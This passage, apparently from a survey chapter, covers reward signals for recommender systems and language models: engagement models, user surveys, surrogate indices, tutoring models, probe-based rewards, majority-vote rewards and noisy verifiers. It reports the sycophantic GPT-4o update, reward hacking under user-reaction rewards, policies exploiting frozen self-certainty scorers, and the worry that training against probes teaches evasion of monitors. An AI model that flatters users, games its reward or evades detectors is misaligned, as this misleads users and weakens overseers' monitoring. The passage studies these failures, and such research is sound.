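| Linger over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quote the tweet | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The zeros are negative results that Milli and colleagues rounded up. The independent model's figure for a click was −1.194, and 8 of its 13 estimates were negative. Without the two arrows, a click counted as evidence against value, since 0.316 is below the starting probability of 0.5. Seven other behaviours that ought to count in a notification's favour also counted against it. A system trained on that estimate would have learned to avoid notifications that people click. All three models used the same anchor, so the whole difference between them comes from what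 the designer assumed about the other signals.

They found the missing arrows because the result looked absurd. An error that lowered the estimate for a click from 0.8 to 0.65 would have looked reasonable, and probably nobody would have investigated it. Because they revised the model until its ordering was sensible, that ordering is weak evidence for the full model. They evaluated only agreement with expectation, which is one of five kinds of evidence that the standards for educational and psychological testing call for. They suggest comparing the estimates with users' survey answers but don't report such a comparison.

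The full model also requires the rate at which people click on worthless notifications, which can't be estimated from the anchor. Milli and colleagues estimated it from notifications that Twitter had sent at random and others that its algorithm had chosen, assuming that none of the random ones had value and half of the chosen ones did. In the example above, click rates of 24% for random notifications and 30% for chosen ones would give the correct 0.6. If a fifth of the random ones had been valuable, the same click rates would give 0.67. The researchers call the approach a rough heuristic, partly because an algorithm trained to attract clicks may choose notifications that people click for reasons other than value.

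The estimate of exactly 1 for quoting a tweet is also somewhat doubtful. The calculation gives 1 whenever nobody who quotes a tweet also presses "See less often", and people who quote a tweet to attack it may not want to see fewer like it.

### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

A platform can also ask people directly. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets them answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of viewers who see it respond, so the platform gets at most about one answer per 10,000 views. To use the answers as a reward, it has to train a model that predicts how other viewers would have answered.

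Meta describes such a system in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Randomly chosen viewers rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Engineers convert each rating to a yes or no and train a small model to predict it. The model's inputs are the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as how likely the viewer is to like or share the video. The ranking system then promotes videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest.

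Meta previously inferred interest from rules of thumb about behaviour. Viewers confirmed 48.3% of the videos that those rules marked as matching their interests. The new model raised that to 63.2%, and it found 66.1% of all matching videos, up from 45.4%. Meta reports that a test on more than 10 million users produced 5.4% more high survey ratings, 6.84% fewer low ones and 5.2% more engagement. These are a company's figures for its own product. The ratings also appear to come from the same kind of survey that the model learned to predict, so a flaw in the survey question would inflate both the reward and the test result.

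The choice of survey question matters a good deal. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 Meta paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 responses from 18 countries. The first was whether the video matched the viewer's interests, the second whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. A model given only the viewer's history and behaviour predicted whether they would come back the next day with 78.0% accuracy. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%, while the other two answers made no significant difference.

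This is good evidence that people can predict whether they will return, and it is enough to justify using the question about returning on a platform that wants people to return. It isn't evidence that this question measures benefit better than "was this worth your time?", because someone may expect to return to an app they wish they used less. When Bakhshi and colleagues put predicted answers into the ranking system for 14 days, sessions per user rose by only about 0.03%, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reports of content by 1.36%. The two declines are more persuasive because they come from actions outside the survey. Bakhshi and colleagues say the experiment does not establish longer-term effects on users.

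Satisfaction can also rise without any improvement in what users see. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites research on placebo controls, settings that do nothing but may still make users more satisfied.

#### The people who don't answer

Predicting everyone's answer from a few works only if the people who answer are representative of those who don't. Suppose a platform surveys 500 eager users and 500 reluctant users about a video that 80% of the eager users and 40% of the reluctant users like. If 10% of the eager users and 2% of the reluctant users answer, the platform receives 50 eager answers, 40 of them favourable, and 10 reluctant answers, 4 of them favourable. It measures 73% approval, although only 60% of all the users like the video.

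*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok corrects for uneven response rates. A second model predicts how likely each user is to answer, and each answer is weighted by one divided by that probability. In the example, an eager user's answer counts 10 times and a reluctant user's counts 50 times. The weighted total is 600 favourable answers out of 1,000, which matches the correct figure of 60%.

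The correction assumes that, among users with the same predicted chance of answering, those who answer feel the same on average as those who don't. The survey data can't confirm this. If a reluctant user answers only when a video has annoyed them, each of those complaints counts 50 times and the estimate comes out too low. Kuaishou's survey leaves out videos that people abandon at once, because it appears only after a viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. Bakhshi and colleagues placed their surveys at random, including on videos that viewers had skipped.

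At TikTok, weighting improved the prediction of who would dislike a video. Yu and colleagues measured this by the chance that the model ranks a disliked video above one that was not disliked, which rose from 0.742 to 0.766 overall and from 0.71 to 0.855 in the quarter of users least likely to answer. They could calculate these figures only for people who answered, so the improvement shows that the model handles reluctant respondents better but is weak evidence about people who never respond. Yu and colleagues also report that a corrected rate of complaints about sexual content fell by 3.9%, compared with 1.44% without the correction. The corrected rate uses the same model of who answers, so errors in that model would affect it too.

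### Early signs of a late benefit

Some benefits take months to appear, which is too long for a training run or product test. Medicine has long used surrogates, early measurements that stand in for a later outcome. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combined many such measurements into a surrogate index. The designer uses past records to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early ones, then runs a short experiment and applies the model to everyone in it. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

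*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions. The first is that, within the experiment, nothing unmeasured influences both who receives the new version and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this. The second, called surrogacy, is that the new version affects the late outcome only through the early measurements, so once we know a person's early measurements and background, knowing which version they received would not help predict their late outcome. The third, comparability, is that early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the past records.

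Suppose that in a school's records each extra point on an early quiz goes with half a point more on the final exam, and a new version of the homework assistant raises quiz scores by 10 points. The index predicts a gain of 5 exam points. It could be wrong in several ways:

- The new version also leads students to stop practising alone, which costs them 8 exam points whatever their quiz score. The true effect is then a loss of 3, because part of it bypasses the quiz.
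- Hard-working students do well on both quiz and exam, and a quiz point gained through the assistant is really worth only a tenth of an exam point. The true gain is then 1.
- Students in the old records took the quiz alone, and now they take it with the assistant open, so the old relation between quiz and exam no longer holds.

An early measurement can improve while the late outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an unmeasured trait like diligence breaks the surrogacy assumption even when the whole effect on the late outcome runs through the early measurements. More measurements can capture more of the effect, but they don't by themselves remove the trait's influence.

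#### Tests on real experiments

Netflix has checked the method against past experiments that ran long enough to measure the longer-term outcome directly. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 200 experiments with 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalization algorithms and used the first 14 days of each to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days. The predicted and measured outcomes led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

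That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day readings showed no significant effect, so a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. The figures for successful variants are more informative. Of the variants Netflix would have launched using the 14-day index, 79% also deserved a launch on the 63-day reading. Those launches would have included 65% of all the variants that deserved one on the 63-day reading, and none that turned out to be significantly harmful on the outcome Netflix measured. Zhang and colleagues argue that the missed successes are an acceptable trade-off, since Netflix would need only about 53% more experiments to make up for them and could run up to four times as many.

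The test was also fairly easy, because the early and late outcomes were the same quantity and the 63-day average included the first 14 days. Use over two months is also only an indirect measure of whether Netflix is good for the person watching it.

Evidence from other companies is broadly similar. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most thought it rare for a short-term effect and a long-term effect to have opposite signs, though Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The exceptions they list tend to involve the quality of content, pricing, or attempts to extract more money from players of games:

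- Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group saw about 0.4% more posts and was more active by most measures. After two years it was less active.
- YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks and had risen above the comparison group's after three months.
- Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first and was higher than in the comparison group after a year.

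When a surrogate is used as a reward, the exceptions are more worrying than their rarity suggests. The typical experiments in these records test changes that product teams thought were improvements, but training a policy on a surrogate favours anything that raises it, and clickbait is an easy way to raise early engagement. A workshop participant described how this can happen without machine learning. If engagement on day 7 has predicted engagement on day 60, a team can raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the figure then stops being a reliable predictor.

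Estimating the relation from observational records adds its own error. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods based on such records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some estimates had the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer surrogates estimated from past randomized experiments. They add that few companies have enough long experiments for this, and that a surrogate learned from one kind of change may be misleading when applied to another. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix, which has a large collection of experiments, compared a new proxy with its old one by the long-term returns each would have brought across 123 past tests. These tests were chosen for their similarity to the ones Netflix planned to run. Netflix then adopted the new proxy.

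*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to using a surrogate as a reward, because it uses one to learn a policy for treating individual subscribers. The policy learned from the surrogate index performed about as well as one learned from actual revenue over 18 months. A policy learned directly from the first few months' revenue did not detectably improve on existing practice. The result favours the index, although Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison between the two better policies had little power to detect a difference. The late outcome was also revenue, which does not measure the subscriber's benefit.

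### Rewarding a tutor through a model of the student

In tutoring, the late outcome is what the student still knows after the help ends. Tutoring software has traditionally estimated this with a model of the student's knowledge. A standard model, Bayesian knowledge tracing, represents each skill as a hidden yes-or-no variable, much as Milli and colleagues represent value. It includes the probability that a student without the skill guesses correctly and the probability that a student with the skill makes a mistake.

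Suppose a student has a 50% chance of having mastered fractions, the chance of a lucky guess is 20% and the chance of a slip is 10%. After a correct answer, the probability of mastery is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

If the designer rewards the tutor for the rise in estimated mastery, the reward is 0.32. Suppose instead that the tutor gave such a broad hint that a student without the skill had an 80% chance of answering correctly. The correct estimate of mastery would then be 0.53, a rise of only 0.03. If the model still uses 20% for that chance, the reward stays at 0.32, about ten times too high, and training will produce more such hints.

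Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill's *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) describes a teaching policy for a fractions tutor that looked much better than the alternatives when simulated with a model of how students learn, but produced no significant improvement in an experiment with real students. The paper proposes testing each policy on several such models before trying it on students, since a policy that does best under only one may be exploiting that model's assumptions.

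Their later review, *Where's the Reward?* (2019), is more encouraging. In more than half of the experiments they collected, a teaching sequence derived by reinforcement learning significantly outperformed the baseline. The successes were most common where researchers had constrained the policy with established theories of learning. The modelled gains therefore sometimes held for real students, though the systems mostly chose which exercise or activity came next.

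A language-model tutor writes its own explanations and hints, which gives it many more ways to raise a simulated student's score. The judges in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' design are meant to limit this, but they are language models too. The older results suggest that some of the gains from such training will transfer to real students and some will vanish. Few studies of these tutors measure learning in real people, so there is little evidence yet on how much will transfer.

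### Thumbs up, and the GPT-4o update

Users answer a simpler kind of survey when they press thumbs up or thumbs down on a chatbot's response. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had been trained partly on these ratings. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, on May 2.

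According to the post-mortem, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

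It is easy to see how an extra signal could do this without any change to the original one. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 7 and a flattering answer 5, while predicted user ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer still wins by 6.6 to 5.8. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.2. The order reverses when the ratings reach a third of the total. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not disclose its own.)

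OpenAI described a thumbs-down as usually meaning that something had gone wrong, so, like "See less often", it is a fairly reliable sign of a bad outcome. A thumbs-up, like a favourite on Twitter, is weaker evidence of a good outcome because people also press it for reasons other than having received good help.

The checks before release mostly repeated the error. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the model. But a live test of whether users like the answers will favour a model that has learned to please them. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the quantitative results were positive, which it later called the wrong decision.

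OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try models early. These changes concern release decisions. OpenAI did not promise in the post-mortem to stop using ratings in training.

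Meta published a more direct test of training on user reactions the same month. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's answer would receive a "Love" reaction, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test, but optimising for them also encouraged reward hacking, so the team had to balance the new reward carefully against the other two. The increase shows that a sparse user signal can steer a language model. Because the model was trained to attract Love reactions, getting more of them can't show whether users received better help.

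## Can a model's own internal state or confidence supply the reward?

Human ratings and reactions are slow and expensive to collect, and people sometimes reward flattery. A language model also produces signals that carry some information about whether an answer is right. Its internal activity tends to differ between true and false claims, and when it answers a question several times, the right answers often agree while the wrong ones vary. Designers have built rewards from both signals. Rewards based on internal activity still need an outside grader to label the data at the start. Rewards based on agreement or confidence need no labels, but so far they have been much less stable.

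### Reading a concept from a network's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether some concept applies, such as whether a claim is false. To train one, a designer runs the model on labelled examples, records the activations and fits the classifier to the labels, without changing the model.

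The probe outputs the probability that a claim is false, which makes it a natural estimate of a quantity that can't be observed directly. To be useful, it should score false claims higher than true ones. It should also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are false.

Some evidence suggests that models use the information that probes find. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only its activations before it had written anything. The predictions were moderately accurate, and they stayed about as accurate when the probe could use less than 1% of the activations. Setting the most informative 1% of activations in a single layer to zero cut one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four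 layers. Zeroing a random 1% left it at 74.6%. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the chosen activations may just be unusually large.

### From probe to reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to hallucinate less, meaning to make fewer claims that the evidence doesn't support. The work comes from Goodfire, which studies the internals of neural networks. Checking a long factual answer usually takes a stronger model with web search, and Gemma's answers contained about 65 checkable claims each. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled about 5 million of these claims and found 23% unsupported. The researchers then asked Gemma to reconsider the unsupported claims and had Gemini grade its attempts to retract or correct them.

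Four probes learned to imitate Gemini's labels. Training could then compute its rewards without Gemini:

1. The policy, which starts as a copy of Gemma, writes a long answer to a factual question.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answer. One probe reads its activations and locates the checkable claims, such as names, dates and citations.
3. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination. Claims that score 0.7 or more go on to the next step.
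4. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 short continuations. In each, it can maintain the claim, retract it or correct it.
5. The frozen copy processes the continuations. A third probe estimates whether a retraction withdrew the right thing, and a fourth estimates whether a correction fixed the error without adding a new one.
6. The frozen copy also judges in words whether each continuation is legible and specific. An illegible one earns −0.2 and a vague one earns 0. Otherwise the reward is the relevant probe's probability, kept between 0.1 and 0.95.
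7. Reinforcement learning updates the policy with these rewards.

Retractions are easier than corrections, so the designers multiplied the reward for retractions by 0.65 and added a penalty that grew whenever retractions exceeded 40% of the total. The policy still mostly retracted at first. After 60 training steps, it properly retracted about 50% of the hallucinations that the probes had caught and corrected fewer than 3%. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

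On held-out data, the second probe scored a random hallucination above a random supported claim 94% of the time. Prasad and colleagues report that the probes were also well calibrated. The task was harder in use, because the probe had to read the trained policy's activations and rely on another probe to mark where each claim began and ended. At the 0.7 threshold, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, but it caught only 56% of all hallucinations.

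### Where the 58% came from

Prasad and colleagues divide the full system's 58% reduction in hallucinations into three parts. The trained policy hallucinates less even without retractions or corrections, which accounts for 10 points. Another 35 points come from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer while the policy generates it, since the policy makes fewer false claims once they are in its context. The last 13 points come from the hallucinations that those insertions repair.

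This division understates the effect of training, which also improved the retractions and corrections themselves. The untrained model makes a better comparison when it has the same probes and the same chance to correct itself. Averages over the three runs in the paper's full results give:

| System | Hallucinations left per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10% |
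| Original Gemma with probes and insertions | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained policy with probes and insertions | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 continuations | 7.4 | 58% |

With the probes running, training therefore added about 26 points, and best-of-32 selection added about one more. Fine-tuning Gemma to imitate the graded examples, without reinforcement learning, gave a 39% reduction in a single run.

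Selection helped the untrained model more. The original Gemma properly fixed or retracted about 17% of the caught hallucinations with one attempt each. When the probes chose the best of 256 attempts, the figure rose to 34%. When Gemma chose by rating its own attempts from 1 to 10, the figure was only 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on those written ratings had made the policy hallucinate more. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its errors that was missing from its written judgments.

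The improvement doesn't come from making fewer claims. The trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, and 59.1 with the insertions. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In about 3% of answers, the insertions disrupted the text. Asked about a real Supreme Court case, the policy first corrected a detail, later wrote that it had never heard of the case, and then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written.

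The reward also introduced a systematic error, because it is given for good retractions and corrections but never for maintaining a claim, even though some flagged claims are true. The original Gemma model defended between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the probes flagged by mistake. The trained policy defended almost none, so it withdrew or "corrected" about one true claim per answer. The 58% figure already counts each of these as a new hallucination, but a less precise detector would make this habit more harmful.

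Another reason for caution is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final system, using the same prompts. As with Meta's viewer surveys, a bias in the labels would affect both the reward and the test. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

The probes were much cheaper to run than the original grader. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the data for the probes. If each labelling request used one paid search at the same price, the labels would have cost roughly $60,000, so the saving on a single training run is probably closer to fivefold. Later runs could reuse the labels.

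### Training against a detector

The main objection to this method is that training a model against a detector can teach it to evade the detector instead of changing the behaviour. Developers also use probes to monitor deployed models, so this training could make their monitoring unreliable as well as the reward.

Prasad and colleagues reply that their reward probes read a frozen model, so the policy can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. It can influence the probes only through the text it writes, and other parts of the reward require that text to be legible and specific. They conclude that in this case the intended behaviour was easier for the policy to learn than evading the probe. The number of hallucinations that Gemini judged properly handled rose, which supports their conclusion because Gemini's grades were not part of the reward. They accept that further optimisation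 could change the result. Their run lasted 360 steps, and some failures described below appeared only after many more.

### Rewards from agreement and confidence

Other designers use rewards that require no grader. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rewards on mathematics problems with definite answers.

In majority voting, the policy answers the same question many times. The most common final answer becomes the label. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The method assumes that the policy's answers agree more often when they are correct.

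Self-confidence rewards use the probabilities that the policy assigned to its own words. One version averages their logarithms:

r̂(x, y) = (1/T) · Σ log π(word t | prompt and earlier words)

where T is the number of words or word fragments in the answer. Other versions measure how concentrated the probabilities are at each step. All of them assume that a confident answer is more likely to be correct.

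Majority voting can look accurate even on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi report that in *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025), the study that introduced the method, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. To see how both can be true, suppose the policy gives 64 answers to each of 100 questions.

- On 37 questions the majority is right, so all 64 rewards are right.
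- On the other 63, the wrong answers are scattered. The most common wrong answer appears 6 times, the right answer appears twice, and the remaining 56 answers are other mistakes. The 6 get a reward they don't deserve and the 2 miss one they do. The other 56 correctly get 0.

The number of correct rewards is 37 × 64 + 63 × 56 = 5,896 out of 6,400, or 92%.

Most of those correct rewards are zeros for wrong answers. On the 63 hard questions, every answer that earns a reward is wrong. With GRPO, each copy of the most common wrong answer has an advantage of +3.11, while each right answer has −0.32, the same as the scattered mistakes. Training therefore makes that wrong answer more common. If it grows from 6 copies to 32 and the right answer disappears, half the rewards on that question are wrong. If it grows to 64, all of them are. Reward accuracy in this example could fall from 92% to 37% even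 if the labels stay the same.

### Why the reward rises while accuracy falls

He and colleagues derive this tendency from the standard training objective. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that match the majority, and β the strength of the KL penalty, measured from the current policy. The policy that maximises the objective has a new share of

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a share of 40% becomes 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each update, but in the same direction. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and its share rises at every update, the policy ends up giving only that answer. They extend the analysis to the confidence rewards, which also strengthen whatever the model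 already prefers.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on a large set of mathematics problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training with the real answers on three contest benchmarks. Then performance on the benchmarks fell while the estimated reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one of these runs dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

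He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per question, across five rewards. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words favours short answers. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-word answer about 0.00003, so the policy learned to be very brief. Averaging the model's uncertainty over the words removes the advantage of short answers, but repeated text is easy to predict, so the policy learned to repeat itself. Majority voting and a measure called self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with a uniform guess, degraded more slowly.

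He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward, and its preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only 3. In the other 22, training just made the model surer of its initial answer. Training on a problem where the model favoured a wrong answer could still improve its answers to other problems. In a small test, training on any one of six such problems led the model to solve two unrelated problems that it had previously got wrong.

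These rewards can therefore be useful in short runs or on small sets of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that in *TTRL*, training on the unlabelled test questions raised one model's score on AIME 2024, a set of contest problems, from 12.9 to 40.2. The model may have seen some of these problems before, which complicates many results on that benchmark. Average scores can also hide losses. When the survey pooled results from three models, it found that they lost the correct answer to 21.6% of problems after training and gained it on only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. This can happen because the policy becomes more consistent on problems it already solves most of the time.

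Freezing the model that supplies the score doesn't by itself stop the policy from exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi cite *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao et al., 2026), in which a policy exploited a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the policy resisted exploitation for the full 150. Goodfire's frozen probes resisted it for longer on a different task. A plausible reason is that the probes were trained on labels checked against the web, whereas self-certainty isn't checked against anything outside the model.

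### How a little outside verification helps

A reward based on agreement fails when the policy settles on a wrong answer and nothing contradicts it. An outside check only needs to break up enough of these mistaken majorities. Gupta and Joshi describe three ways to do this.

*JURY-RL* (Chen et al., 2026) takes the majority answer and then requires a proof of it. Software translates the question and that answer into a formal statement, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has to accept a proof of the statement. Only one answer per question needs checking, however many the policy wrote. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when the reward used the real answers. The method also matched training with real answers on two other models. Lean can confirm only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a wrong answer can still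 pass if the translation is wrong. The pipeline's precision was 84.5%.

Adding a few real labels can also work. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang et al., 2026), correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Random selection probably picks too many problems that the majority already got right.

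A third approach gives some votes more weight. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao et al., 2026) used a verifier so unreliable that only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were right. Even so, giving approved answers extra weight beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Suppose the right answer has 3 votes and the most common wrong answer has 4. The verifier approves 2 of the votes for the right answer, none for the most common wrong answer, and 4 for other wrong answers, so only a third of its approvals are correct. If approved votes count twice, the right answer wins 5 to 4, because the approved mistakes are scattered across different answers.

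Discarding every answer the same verifier rejected made results worse. A strict filter can eliminate the right answer, while a weighted vote can still select it.

Each of these fixes has been tested in only a few experiments, nearly all in mathematics, where an outside check is relatively easy to find. He and colleagues recommend looking for other tasks that are easier to check than to solve. For example, an integral can be hard to find, but a program can test a proposed answer numerically at a few points. Methods that stabilise the vote without outside information have delayed collapse in several studies, but Gupta and Joshi note that these methods can't correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

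## How much random error can training tolerate, and can it be corrected?

A verifier can improve training even if most of the answers it approves are wrong, because random errors favour no particular answer and mostly cancel out over many answers. These errors do weaken the training signal, by an amount that depends on how often the verifier approves wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

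### How random error weakens the signal

Correctness is a latent quantity, with r* = 1 for a right answer and r* = 0 for a wrong one. The verifier's verdict, r̂, is a noisy reading of it. A right answer passes unless it meets a false negative, and a wrong answer passes only through a false positive, so

average of r̂ = false positive rate + J · r*

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

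The first term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones. The verifier in the earlier example, with a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, has a J of 0.7.

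GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which usually weakens the signal further. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The errors above reduce this gap by a larger fraction on hard questions. If half the policy's answers are right, the gap falls from 2.0 to 1.41, about 70% of its value without errors. If only 5% are right, the errors also raise σ from 0.22 to 0.34, and the gap falls from 4.59 to 2.05, or 45% of its value without errors.

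False positives do more damage than false negatives on hard questions, because more answers are wrong than right. Suppose 5% of answers are right and J is 0.3. A false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.6 give a gap of 0.94, but swapping the two rates gives 0.62. This may explain a result that Gupta and Joshi report from Rad and colleagues' experiments, which trained a small Qwen model to write Python. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did.

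### Slower learning or a worse result?

Rad and colleagues ask whether random error changes only the speed of learning or also where it ends. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. In their simplified model of GRPO, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out eventually, however noisy the verifier. At zero, training has no systematic effect, and below zero, wrong answers take over. In the Python experiments, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

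In this model, training with a positive J always eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, but it can take much longer. Late in clean training, almost every answer passes, so σ becomes very small, and dividing by it amplifies the remaining signal. False negatives keep σ larger, which limits this amplification. The share of wrong answers then falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², so a further tenfold reduction takes ten times as much training instead of about three times. If the training budget is fixed, the model therefore finishes with lower accuracy than it would after clean training.

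The model also leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the policy that maximises the standard objective multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by e^(J/β). Suppose 30% of answers are right at the start and β is 0.5. A perfect verifier raises this to 76%, a verifier with a J of 0.7 to 63%, and one with a J of 0.3 to 44%. Longer training can't close these gaps. For GRPO with its usual division, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that as long as J is positive, accuracy settles above its starting level but strictly below the level clean rewards would reach.

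All of this assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger behave very differently.

### Correcting the reward

A designer who knows both error rates can undo their effect on the average:

corrected reward = (r̂ − false positive rate) / J

With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.286 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.143. The averages are then what they should be:

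right answer: 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1
wrong answer: 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0

The correction doesn't identify any individual mistake. A wrong answer that slips through now earns 1.286 instead of 1.

The correction also makes the reward more variable. Its two possible values are 1/J apart, so the variance added by errors grows as 1/J². With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, J is 0.1, a pass is worth 6 and a failure is worth −4. A right answer still averages 1, but bringing the standard error of that average down to 0.1 takes about 2,500 verdicts, compared with about 33 when J is 0.7.

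The method comes from work on classifiers trained on mislabelled data. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, applied it to reinforcement learning and extended it to rewards with more than two levels. They describe the errors with a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each observed reward for each true one, and use its inverse to calculate the corrected rewards. The matrix adjustment in the Twitter study works the same way. They prove that Q-learning, which learns the long-run value of each action, still converges to the best policy. For two reward levels, their upper bound on the amount of experience needed grows as 1/J².

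One correction for random reward errors improved PPO's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% when the error rate was 10%, and by 80.8% when it was 30%. It estimates the error rates by comparing repeated observations of the same situation. This works only if the true reward in that situation is always the same, because otherwise it would be impossible to distinguish errors from real variation.

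The correction has no effect when applied directly to GRPO's rewards. In the earlier example, three of eight answers passed, so each passing answer had an advantage of +1.29 and each failing answer had −0.77. Correcting the rewards moves the group's mean from 0.375 to 0.393 and its standard deviation from 0.48 to 0.69. The advantages stay the same, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any uniform shift or stretch. The designer therefore has to apply the correction after the normalisation or change the normalisation.

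### Corrections for language models

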